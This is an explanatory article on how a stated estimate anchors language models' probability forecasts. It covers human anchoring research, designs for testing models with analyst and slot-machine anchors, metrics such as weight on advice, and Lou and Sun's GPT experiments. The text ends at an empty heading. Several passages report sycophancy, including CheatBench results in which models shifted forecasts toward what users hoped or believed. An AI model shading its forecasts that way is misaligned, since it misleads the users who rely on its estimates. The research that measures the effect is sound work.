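# How a stated estimate shifts a language model's forecast: anchoring, framing and how they are measured

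## Anchoring in people and probability forecasts from language models

Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates close to a number seen beforehand. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s. Researchers now test for it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people and firms increasingly ask them how likely future events are.

The simplest test uses two prompts. The first is "Will the European Central Bank cut its main interest rate before 30 June 2027? Give a probability." The second adds the sentence "An analyst puts this at 70%." Suppose a model answers 45% to the first prompt and 58% to the second. The 70% is the anchor, a number in the prompt that comes before the model's own estimate. The first prompt is the control condition, and the 45% answer is the baseline. The shift is the anchored estimate minus the baseline, here 13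 percentage points.

It is harder to say whether those 13 points are a mistake. Analysts sometimes have relevant knowledge about central banks, so a sensible forecaster who hears a competent analyst's estimate moves some way towards it. A number from a source that could have relevant knowledge is an informative anchor. If the extra sentence had been about a slot machine stopping at 70, the number would have been an irrelevant anchor, because it contained no information about interest rates. Any systematic shift towards an irrelevant anchor is an error.

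### The wheel of fortune

The best-known demonstration of anchoring in people used an arbitrary number. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) asked participants to estimate various percentages, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each one, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether this number was higher or lower than the true value, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. For the question about African countries, the median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

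The share of African countries in the United Nations is a fact anyone could have looked up, and much of the later work on language models also uses factual quantities. This matters when applying the results to forecasts, because a model may have memorised such facts from its training text but cannot have memorised what a central bank will do next year.

Asking participants to compare a quantity with an anchor and then estimate it became a standard way to produce anchoring. The comparison makes them consider the anchor as a possible answer. A passing remark about an analyst's estimate does not, so results from one set-up may not carry over to the other.

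People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few terms, which gave a larger partial result in the descending case, and then adjusted upward too little.

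### Where the human effect holds and where it fails

The anchoring effect on general-knowledge questions has replicated well. In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman asked 156 Berkeley students to estimate 15 quantities, with one group seeing no anchors. For one quantity measured in miles, the median estimate was 800 without an anchor, 300 after a low one and 1,500 after a high one. An international replication project (Klein and colleagues, 2014) repeated four such questions with about 5,000 people and found the effect again, though the raw gaps between groups were smaller than in 1995. *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which the effect remains after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

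In their own experiment, they asked 732 people online about past hotel prices in Rome, again a factual quantity. Some people saw an anchor of $134 or $546, and others saw none. The gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups was 2.4 times larger when people gave a single average than when they spread their belief over a range of prices. Both anchors also made those spreads narrower than they were without an anchor. So an anchor can make people more certain as well as shift their estimates, and the measured size of the effect depends on the answer format.

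The evidence for anchoring is much weaker when the number is visibly random or merely happens to be nearby. In a 2003 experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 55 business students considered paying a price that matched the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Students with higher digits tended to name higher prices. A close replication in 2010 found much the same. But Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found no effect in 2012 with an openly random number, and neither did Ioannidis and Offerman in 2020 after rolling dice. Both teams asked for selling prices instead of buying prices, which may also matter. A much larger replication of a 2008 study of incidental anchors, numbers that are just part of the surroundings, also found no effect. These experiments mostly concern what people would pay, so they don't overturn the wheel-of-fortune result,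 but they make it unsafe to assume that any stray number will move any judgment.

### Why an anchor might work

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the given number, move in the right direction and stop too soon. According to a rival account, selective accessibility, considering the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, and those facts make nearby values seem more plausible. A third explanation is that people treat the number as a hint because they assume nobody would mention it without a reason.

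The hint account fits the failures with dice fairly well, since a die roll in plain sight is a poor hint. It also makes some anchoring look reasonable. Anchors greatly shift people's estimates of how many babies are born each day, which hardly anyone knows, but only slightly shift their estimates of the distance from San Francisco to New York, about which people have some idea. Someone who weighed a hint against existing knowledge would show the same pattern. But when Chapman and Johnson asked their participants in 1999, only about a third said they had thought the anchor informative, and among them the link between anchor and answer was about four times weaker than among the rest. This is evidence against hints explaining all anchoring, and several mechanisms may operate at once.

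None of these accounts was developed to explain language models. A model could show the same pattern for a different reason, so a shift alone is not enough to identify the process that produced it.

### Framing effects

Anchoring adds a number to the prompt, while a framing effect is a change in the estimate that comes from rewording the same content. Suppose a model is asked for the probability that a company will meet its next quarterly sales target. In one prompt it is told that the company met its target in 7 of the last 10 quarters, and in another that the company missed its target in 3 of the last 10, which is the same record. If the model reliably gives 72% after the first wording and 64% after the second, the difference of 8 percentage points is a framing effect.

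Anchoring and framing are not always easy to separate. The ascending and descending products have identical content, so the difference between students' estimates of them is a framing effect by this definition, even though Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to an anchor that the students computed themselves. The sales example also replaces a 7 with a 3, so an experimenter would want to know whether the digits or the wording caused any shift in the forecast.

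### How a language model comes to state a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one, adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again. When a model answers "45%", it has produced those characters in the same way, often after several paragraphs of written reasoning. The probability that the model assigns to writing "45" next is different from the 45% chance that its answer gives to the event, though the two are easy to confuse.

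The analyst's 70% is part of the text so far, so every later token depends on it to some degree, including the tokens of any reasoning before the answer. Training determines how strong this influence is, and it can only be measured by testing the model.

Sampling is also why the same prompt can yield different forecasts. Suppose the model answers "40%" with a probability of 0.55 and "50%" with a probability of 0.45. Two runs of the prompt will then differ by 10 points about half the time. A setting called temperature controls this spread. It divides the model's raw scores for the candidate tokens before they are converted into probabilities, so a value below 1 makes the most likely token even more likely. In this example, a temperature of 0.6 would raise the leading answer's share from 55% to about 58% of runs, and at a temperature near zero it would appear in almost every run. If the model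 reasons before answering, an early difference in wording can lead to a different argument. A system that searches the web may also find different pages on each run.

Comparing one plain answer with one anchored answer may just measure noise. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a test environment for forecasting systems, uses four separate runs for every forecast date and a temperature of 0.6 in its training experiments.

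Forecasting setups also differ in how much material the model receives with the question. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), each model received only the text of a prediction-market question, with no search and no market price, and returned a probability. This is close to the control condition of an anchoring experiment. Commercial forecasting systems work very differently, as described below.

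### What makes a forecast good

One requirement for a forecaster is to be well calibrated, which means that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen, and likewise at every other level. People are often poorly calibrated, and the direction of their error depends on how the question is asked. Tversky and Kahneman had one group name values for quantities such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, choosing each value so that there was a 10% chance of the truth lying beyond it. The truth lay beyond it 24% of the time. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave odds on whether the truth lay beyond them. Odds of 9 to 1 against would have been consistent with the first group's values, but the median answer was 3 to 1. The second group erred in the opposite direction, as events to which it gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time.

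If 30% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but has not distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and perfect foresight scores 0. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, while answering 30% to every question in the set above scores 0.21 without using any information about individual events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* compares its models with a base-rate forecast of this sort for that reason.

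The Brier score is also what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, a forecaster who wants the best score has an incentive to report a true belief. The algebra is short. If an event really has probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term is out of the forecaster's hands, and the rest is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

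The same formula measures how a shift affects the score. Suppose the baseline forecast is 40% and an anchor moves it to 55%. If the true probability is 40%, the shift worsens the score by 0.0225 per question on average. If it is 60%, the shift improves the forecast, and the avoidable part of the score falls from 0.04 to 0.0025. The true probability of a single event can't be observed, so testing whether informative anchors help or harm takes many questions with known outcomes. Outcomes aren't needed to judge a shift toward an irrelevant anchor, such as a number from a slot machine, because the number is no reason to change the forecast.

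### Anchors in ordinary use

Forecasting systems often encounter other people's estimates. In July 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes it answered 7%, with 212 sources. Part of its stated case was that experts, as late as 2025, did not expect a cold vaccine within five years, so someone else's forecast had gone into its own. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that another firm, Preseen, is trying to score the track records of news pundits to decide which of them its system should use.

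A model can also rely almost completely on such a figure. ForecastBench, a public benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, gave some models the current market forecast along with the question. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that several models copied it; OpenAI's GPT-4.5 returned the exact market figure on 26 of 122 questions. Markets are accurate enough for copying to score well, but such a score is weak evidence of the model's own judgment. Users also supply anchors when they mention their own guesses. The effect is then hard to separate from sycophancy, a model's tendency to move towards what its user believes or wants beyond what the evidence warrants.

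These systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human results in that comparison date from 2024. In a more direct contest, reported in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters were ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The best AI forecasters are mostly specialised systems, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

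## Designing and scoring a test with an analyst's figure

Comparing forecasts made with and without an analyst's figure is useful only if nothing else could explain the difference, so most of the design work goes into ruling out other explanations.

### Questions the model cannot have seen resolved

A model that already knows how an event turned out will answer close to 0% or 100% whatever the prompt contains, so its knowledge of the outcome will look like resistance to anchoring.

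Researchers often test models on questions that resolved after the training cutoff, the date published by the developer after which the training data supposedly includes no new text. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that these dates are unreliable. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and answered that it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues concede that this may have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a visit in October. They suggest the model's release date as a safer limit, since developers rarely change a model's weights after release. Developers also give cutoffs by month rather than by day. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026)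 treats each cutoff as the first day of the month, so a model's training data may cover some events that count as unseen.

A model can sometimes deduce an outcome it has never read about. Suppose a researcher in 2025 reuses a 2021 question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the question has already resolved can infer the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier forecasting dataset had resolved early and needed no forecasting.

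Questions that are still open avoid both problems. They are impractical for measuring accuracy because researchers have to wait for the outcomes, but researchers can measure the size of a shift the same day.

Another drawback of open questions from public forecasting sites is that the model's training text may include human forecasts, since people may have been betting on the questions and explaining their reasoning for years. The model's baseline may then already reflect the figure that the experimenter presents as new information. Writing new questions for the test reduces this risk.

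The prompt's wording also needs care. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asks for forecasts of stock returns, with probabilities to four decimal places. Rounding to the nearest 5% could hide a shift of 2 points, and a finer format at least makes it possible for the shift to appear. Some prompts also tell the model to assume that the stock will still be listed on the day in question. Without that instruction, one model might allow for a delisting while another ignored the possibility.

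### The prompts and what each one rules out

Suppose the question is whether Norway's central bank will raise its main interest rate between 1 January and 30 June 2027. The experimenter sends the model six versions of this question.

| Version | Sentence added to the question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | Gives the baseline |
| High analyst | "An analyst puts this at 60%." | Tests for a shift upwards |
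| Low analyst | "An analyst puts this at 10%." | Separates anchoring from drift |
| High slot machine | "A slot machine has just stopped at 60%." | Tests whether the source matters |
| Low slot machine | "A slot machine has just stopped at 10%." | Tests whether the source matters |
| Analyst without a figure | "An analyst has studied this question." | Measures drift directly |

Drift here means a change in the estimate that doesn't depend on the size of the analyst's number. For example, a model might take an analyst's interest as a sign that a rate rise is under discussion, and raise its estimate whatever the figure. Suppose the baseline is 30% and the model answers 42% after the high anchor of 60%. It may have moved 40% of the way to the anchor, or the mention of an analyst may have added 12 points by itself. Testing the low anchor as well distinguishes these explanations, because the answer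 should fall below 30% if the cause is anchoring and be 42% again if it is drift.

The same argument works when both processes occur together. If the model travels a fraction *w* of the distance from its baseline *b* to the anchor, and drift adds *d* points, the two shifts are

$$\text{high: } w(A_H-b)+d \qquad\qquad \text{low: } w(A_L-b)+d,$$

where $A_H$ and $A_L$ are the high and low anchors. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $w(A_H-A_L)$, and the drift cancels.

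*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, asked models for the odds that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years. In some prompts, the user was about to invest in an AI company and hoped it wouldn't. A lower estimate in that case looks like telling investors what they want to hear, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in an earlier round of testing every model also lowered its estimate when the user was betting on a crash.

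The control condition is just as important. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* used an official figure as its baseline instead of unanchored estimates, because people found it hard to estimate how common the diseases were without a hint. If people generally overestimate how common they are, that error then counts as anchoring whenever the anchor is high. The study asked about a present fact, but a forecasting test would have the same fault if it used a market price in place of the model's own unanchored forecast.

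The slot machine prompts show whether the model responds to the number's source or just to its digits. If the forecast moves as far with the slot machine as with the analyst, the source isn't affecting it. Every anchored version has to use the same digits in the same position in the prompt. If one version includes the traditional anchoring question of whether the true probability is above or below the number, all of them have to include it.

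### Separate sessions and repeated runs

Studies of advice usually ask people for an estimate, show them the advice and ask again. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), an early comparison of human and model forecasts, used this order with language models. After a model had made its forecast, a further prompt gave it the median prediction of a human forecasting tournament.

The model's first answer is still in the text when it gives its second, so the second depends on both that answer and the analyst's figure. Asking for the second answer in a new session keeps the first from influencing it, which isn't possible with people. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) took their control and anchored answers from independent calls to the model. Their anchoring test was about allocating a budget rather than forecasting, and each test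 used a single anchor, such as "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" One such pair of answers can't separate anchoring from drift, but several pairs with different anchors could.

Separate sessions measure how an analyst's figure affects a forecast the model has not yet made, which is slightly different from measuring its effect in a continuing conversation. A user who gets a forecast and then types "but an analyst says 60%" is asking the model to revise, and a tendency to stay consistent with its first answer may limit the change.

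Each version then needs many runs, because sampling makes the answers vary. The six versions should run in random order in case the model's provider changes its service partway through. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) shuffled separate calls in this way for an experiment on factual quantities that paired a random number generator with a reliable source. Web search should be off, since it could put real analysts' forecasts into the control condition.

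### Shift, weight on advice and anchoring index

Let *b* be the average baseline answer, *A* the anchor and *x* the average answer after the anchor. The shift and the weight on advice are

$$\text{shift} = x-b, \qquad \text{weight on advice} = \frac{x-b}{A-b}.$$

A weight of 0 means the anchor had no influence, and a weight of 1 means the model adopted it. The formula comes from research on advice between people, where the average weight is typically about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*.

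The anchoring index uses both anchors. If $x_H$ and $x_L$ are the average answers after the high and low anchors,

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{x_H-x_L}{A_H-A_L}.$$

*Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, by Jacowitz and Kahneman, introduced the index and set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of estimates from people who saw no anchor. Studies of people often use medians instead of averages, as *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers' Price Judgment* does. Source selectivity is the index for the analyst minus the index for the slot machine. Suppose the analyst's index is 0.36, and the model answers 33% and 29% after the slot machine stops at 60 and 10. The slot machine's index is then (33 − 29)/(60 − 10), or 0.08, and the selectivity is 0.28.

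Replacing every probability *p* with $\ln(p/(1-p))$ gives all these measures in log-odds. In an invented example, a model's baseline is 30%. The model answers 42% when the analyst's figure is 60% and 24% when the figure is 10%.

| Measure | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shift after the 60% anchor | +12 | +0.52 |
| Shift after the 10% anchor | −6 | −0.31 |
| Weight on the 60% anchor | 12/30 = 0.40 | 0.52/1.25 = 0.42 |
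| Weight on the 10% anchor | 6/20 = 0.30 | 0.31/1.35 = 0.23 |
| Anchoring index | 18/50 = 0.36 | 0.83/2.60 = 0.32 |

The two scales give different weights because log-odds stretch distances as probabilities approach zero. The baseline of 30% is closer to 10% than to 60% in percentage points, but slightly further from 10% in log-odds. The model's move from 30% to 24% therefore covers a smaller share of the distance to the low anchor in log-odds, and the weight drops from 0.30 to 0.23. The high anchor's weight hardly changes because 60% is near the middle of the scale.

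Log-odds suit questions about evidence. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026), a measure of how far models follow their users' beliefs, uses them because equal steps in log-odds correspond to equally strong evidence. A move from 50% to 55% is a step of 0.20, while a move from 95% to 99% is a step of 1.65, though it is smaller in percentage points. Percentage points are better for judging the effect on accuracy, because the Brier score depends on squared differences in probability. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%. In one experiment on probabilities, Jhang limited answers to between 0.5% and 99.5% before converting them. A model's results can look different on the two scales, so a study should report both.

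In the example, the weight is larger for the high anchor on both scales. The model may raise its estimate more readily than it lowers it, or it may give both anchors the same weight and also drift upwards. A weight of 0.36 in each direction plus a drift of 1.2 points would produce the same answers. The prompt that mentions an analyst without a figure helps distinguish these explanations. The anchoring index is 0.36 either way, because it averages the two weights in proportion to each anchor's share of the total distance.

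### When the ratios break down

Weight on advice becomes meaningless when the anchor is close to the baseline. If the baseline is 30% and the analyst's figure is 31%, a random shift of 3 points in the average answer gives a weight of 3 or −3. If the two figures are equal, the formula divides by zero, and a model that ignored the analyst would give the same answer as one that copied the analyst. Switching to log-odds doesn't fix either problem.

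This problem is common in studies of people, and researchers handle it in different ways. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of patients with schizophrenia, excluded the 2.33% of first answers that equalled the advice. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* moved weights outside the range from 0 to 1, which were 2.67% of the total, to the nearer end. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* used a related ratio and removed the 12.57% of values that fell outside the range.

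Changing values outside the range to the nearest limit, or removing them, can make a model appear anchored when it isn't. Suppose a model ignores every anchor, and noise gives it weights of −0.1 and 0.1 equally often. The true average is 0. Changing the negative values to 0 gives an average of 0.05, and removing them gives 0.1.

It is better to place the anchors well away from the baseline and to average over runs before dividing. To combine questions, the experimenter can divide the sum of the movements towards the anchors by the sum of the distances from baseline to anchor, so a question with a tiny distance has little influence. The anchoring index is more stable because the experimenter chooses the gap between the two anchors and can keep it wide. With more than two anchors per question, the experimenter can apply the same idea by fitting a regression. For each claim in their test, Botas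 and colleagues fit a line relating the model's expressed belief to the user's in log-odds, then average the slopes.

Different patterns of individual answers can also produce the same average weight. A weight of 0.40 could mean that every answer moved 40% of the way to the analyst's figure, or that the model copied the figure in 40% of the runs and ignored it in the rest. Soll and Larrick raised this objection to average weights in studies of people. A plot of the individual answers would show the difference, as would total variation distance, a measure of how little two sets of answers overlap.

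### How much movement is warranted

A sensible forecaster moves somewhat towards a competent analyst's estimate, and the theory of combining forecasts makes it possible to calculate how far.

Suppose the model and the analyst each estimate the true probability, and neither is too high or too low on average. Their errors have standard deviations, or spreads, of $s_m$ for the model and $s_a$ for the analyst, and the correlation between the errors is *r*. If the combined forecast gives weight *w* to the analyst and 1 − *w* to the model, its average squared error is

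$$V(w) = (1-w)^2 s_m^2 + w^2 s_a^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r\,s_m s_a.$$

The best weight is where the slope of this curve is zero:

$$-2(1-w)s_m^2 + 2w s_a^2 + 2(1-2w)\,r\,s_m s_a = 0.$$

Collecting the terms in *w* gives

$$w^* = \frac{s_m^2 - r\,s_m s_a}{s_m^2 + s_a^2 - 2r\,s_m s_a}.$$

Bates and Granger published this result in 1969, and the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes how later work extended it to more than two forecasts. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) restates its main assumptions, which are that the forecasts are unbiased, loss is measured by squared error, and the weights sum to one. Squared error suits forecasts judged by the Brier score.

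If the spreads are equal, the best weight on the analyst's figure is 0.5 for any correlation below 1. The model should therefore move halfway to that figure, which cuts the spread of its errors by about 29% if the two sets of errors are independent. If the analyst's spread is twice the model's and the errors are independent, the best weight is 0.2. Even a much worse forecaster's figure therefore deserves some weight, provided its errors differ from the model's.

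Advice from a weaker source is less valuable when its errors are correlated with the model's. If the analyst's errors have twice the spread of the model's and the correlation is 0.5, the best weight on the analyst is zero. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) proves that combining two unbiased forecasts reduces the squared error only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller spread to the larger. Above that limit, the formula gives the weaker forecaster a negative weight. The correlation is likely to be substantial, because models and analysts draw on much of the same news, and a model may have seen the analyst's earlier forecasts in training.

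The anchoring index of 0.36 in the invented example could therefore be about right. Measured in points, it would be ideal if the analyst's errors were independent of the model's and had a spread a third larger, or if the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.5 and the analyst's spread were about 15% larger. The same index would be wrong for a much better or much worse analyst. Zero shift is the right response to a real forecaster only in special cases.

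Researchers can estimate the warranted weight from resolved questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, combines the system's forecasts with market prices, using the weights that best predict the outcomes. On one set of questions, where the market was more accurate than the system, market prices received about two thirds of the weight. On questions from ForecastBench, where the system was more accurate, the prices added nothing useful. The right weight for a market price therefore differed greatly between the two sets, even though the system was the same.

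When an adviser chooses between two answers and the prompt gives the adviser's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives the correct change in confidence without fitting any parameters. Suppose a model is 70% confident in an answer, and an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time picks the other one. Bayes' rule divides the model's odds of 7 to 3 by 4, which leaves it 37% confident in its original answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compares a model with this kind of standard on questions with known answers, not forecasts. After opposing advice, the model changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as an ideal reasoner would, but after supporting advice it did so only about 1.1 times as much. An analyst's "60%" comes with no stated accuracy, so Bayes' rule alone can't give the right response to it.

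People give more weight to advice that seems better, though not much more. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. An experimenter could vary the analyst's description in the same way, for instance by adding a track record, and check whether a model moves further towards the figure when the analyst seems more reliable.

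### Comparing one model with another

The same anchor tests models differently when their baselines differ. A figure of 60% is 30 points away from a baseline of 30% but only 5 points away from a baseline of 55%, and a surprising figure may affect a model's forecast differently from an unsurprising one. On each question, the anchors should therefore be equally far from each model's own baseline. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* set anchors for people in a similar way, by multiplying each participant's first estimate by a preset number.

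For probabilities, it works better to measure the distance between anchor and baseline in log-odds than in percentage points. Anchors 1.25 log-odds above and below a baseline of 30% are about 60% and 11%. For a baseline of 5%, they are about 16% and 1.5%, whereas an anchor 30 points lower would be below zero. However, models with different baselines then get different anchors, some more plausible than others. Running a second set with identical anchors for every model would show whether this affects the results.

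Models also differ in how often they give a usable number. On the question about the AI bubble, Phan and colleagues excluded replies that gave a range or a hedge instead of one number, which left three of the models with only 14 to 43 usable replies per 100 in the control condition. If a model declines to answer mainly when an anchor seems absurd, the remaining replies will exaggerate how closely it follows anchors. A report should give the number of refusals and unreadable answers for every version of the prompt.

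Even a little missing data can change a conclusion. In a test of hindsight rather than anchoring, Jhang found a statistically significant difference of 1.64 points between two answer formats for one setting of Google's Gemini Flash, using 89 of 90 questions. When the missing answers were filled in with the least favourable possible values, the difference fell to 1.14 points and was no longer significant.

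Reasoning settings also need to match. Many models can reason for longer or shorter before answering, and longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to discuss the analyst's figure. Companies give these settings labels such as "low" and "high", but one company's "high" need not equal another's, so testing each model at several settings is more informative than using one label for all.

The uncertainty of the results depends mainly on the number of questions. Suppose the shift varies between questions with a standard deviation of 8 points, and between runs of the same question with a standard deviation of 10. With 40 questions and 20 runs of each, the standard error of the average shift is

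$$\sqrt{\frac{8^2}{40}+\frac{10^2}{40\times 20}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}.$$

Treating all 800 runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.45 points, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is. Increasing the runs per question from 20 to 100 leaves it at about 1.3, while doubling the number of questions reduces it to 0.93.

A common way to get the correct interval is a bootstrap clustered by question. The experimenter draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each drawn question together, recalculates the score and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these scores. When two models are compared, each draw should use the same questions for both.

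Rankings need a separate check because an anchoring effect can be clear in a group while the differences between its members are mostly noise. *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores* found in 2025 that anchors moved people's average estimates on 14 of 18 questions, yet none of four ways of scoring individuals was reliable. Asking more questions helps, and models can answer far more than people will. Botas and colleagues resampled their 349 claims many times and found that nearly all of the 138 clear differences between pairs of models kept their direction. They also recalculated the scores using only the prompts to which every leading model gave a usable reply, and the rankings barely changed.

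### The closest published test

No published study appears to have run this exact test, with an analyst's figure and a random one, on forecasting questions across several current models. The nearest is the sycophancy part of *CheatBench*, in which Phan and colleagues asked nine current models for seven forecasts, including the chances of a crewed Mars landing and of a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease, both by 2040. They asked each question in three versions: alone, with a line from a user in the field who expected the event, and with a line from a user in the field who doubted it. Each model answered every version 100 times, each time in a new conversation.

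These users state a belief but no number, so there is no anchor to measure the distance to. Phan and colleagues instead divide each shift by the room available in that direction. If the baseline is 30% and a believer raises it to 37%, the model has moved 7 of the 70 points to certainty, or 10%. This is equivalent to the weight on advice with an anchor of 100% for a believer or 0% for a skeptic. They leave out cases with less than 5 points of room, for the same reason that an anchor close to the baseline is not useful.

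Some models, including Google's Gemini, moved only 1–7% of the available distance towards a believer's estimate but 22–34% towards a skeptic's. Testing only the believer's estimate would have made them seem almost immovable. A DeepSeek model moved about half of the available distance in either direction.

Phan and colleagues picked these seven questions because earlier tests had shown movement in both directions, so the results don't indicate how often models shift on ordinary forecasts. They bootstrapped over replies rather than questions, so their intervals leave out uncertainty about how the models would respond to other questions. The test also has no irrelevant source for comparison, and the speaker is the user, so it can't separate deference to a user from the influence of an outside expert.

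## "An expert said": the GPT experiments and attempts to correct them by prompt

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2025) gave three OpenAI models numbers, some of them predictions by a named person, and tested whether changes to the prompt could remove the numbers' influence. They used 62 questions from Play the Future, a game in which people predict figures such as temperatures, share prices and flight times. The experiment is older than *CheatBench*, which gave its models a user's opinion without a number. Lou and Sun posted a first version of the paper in December 2024, and the *Journal of Computational Social Science* published a later one in 2026.

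Taha Yasseri and Jannie Reher had already used the questions in a study of people, where players of a game forecast future events. By the time Lou and Sun put the questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the events had passed; one question concerns Apple's 2018 developer conference. The models were estimating past quantities, and some of the answers may have been in their training text, though a model is unlikely to have memorised the temperature in one city at 1 PM on a particular Sunday. The answers are also quantities rather than probabilities.

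### One question in four versions

One prompt contains a reference to a beer festival in Ottawa and the question "What will the weather be like at 1 PM in Ottawa, Ontario, on Sunday?" Every version of the prompt gives the temperature at the same time a week earlier, 68°F, but the versions differ in what else they include.

| Version | Added to last Sunday's 68°F |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Low anchor | "Tom from PTF's prediction: 60 F" |
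| High anchor | The same line with 76 F |
| Both anchors | Both of Tom's predictions |

PTF stands for Play the Future. The prompt also includes a warning that hints may not be relevant. It includes a request for an "educated guess" because GPT-4 sometimes refused to predict.

All three models gave a higher average answer when Tom predicted 76°F than when he predicted 60°F. GPT-4 and GPT-4o still did so after each of four corrective instructions. When the prompt included both of Tom's predictions, GPT-4's average answer was very close to its average without them. GPT-4's anchoring index averaged about 0.45 across the questions. At that value, the 16-degree gap between Tom's predictions would produce a gap of about 7 degrees between the answers.

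The control condition also contains an anchor, last Sunday's temperature, so the experiment measures Tom's influence on a model that already has another number to go on. GPT-4 and GPT-4o often seem to have relied heavily on that first number. In 78 of 108 control cases, their answers barely varied over 30 runs, even at a sampling temperature of 0.8. Lou and Sun doubt that the models simply copied it, because the answers varied widely on eight questions where the first hint was irrelevant. But a model could copy a relevant number and still ignore an irrelevant one.

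### How often the answers followed the anchors

Lou and Sun ran each version 30 times and used a t-test to compare the high-anchor and low-anchor answers. The test measures the gap between the two averages relative to the spread within each set of answers. The usual threshold is a p-value below 0.05, which means that a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the anchors made no difference.

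| Type of question | Questions | Comparisons over three models | Higher answer after the higher anchor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anchors are facts, such as last Tuesday's highest and lowest share price | 42 | 126 | 115 |
| Anchors are predictions from Play the Future | 12 | 36 | 36 |
| The first hint is irrelevant | 8 | 24 | No consistent pattern |

GPT-3.5 accounted for 9 of the 11 exceptions. Six of the 11 came from just seven questions about lengths of time, which Lou and Sun suspect the models handle less well than ordinary numbers. People were more strongly anchored than GPT-4 on these questions, with an average index of 0.61 in Yasseri and Reher's study.

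The direction of the gaps is better evidence than the p-values. If Tom's predictions had no influence, each gap would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a model would follow the anchors on all 12 questions only once in 4,096 attempts. The p-values depend heavily on how much a model's answers vary between runs. If the answers are almost identical, even a one-degree gap produces a tiny p-value. Aksoy (2025), in a signed peer review, objects that Lou and Sun ran dozens of tests without correcting for how many they ran, and that a model with steadier answers isn't necessarily more biased. GPT-3.5's answers were more scattered, so chance could more easily reverse a small gap.

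In the eight questions in the last row, the irrelevant information is the background hint, such as a forum's number of subscribers in a question about votes for a post. These questions don't provide the slot machine comparison described earlier, because Lou and Sun never attributed the same number first to Tom and then to a source that couldn't know anything. We therefore can't calculate source selectivity from their results.

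### Whether following the prediction is a mistake

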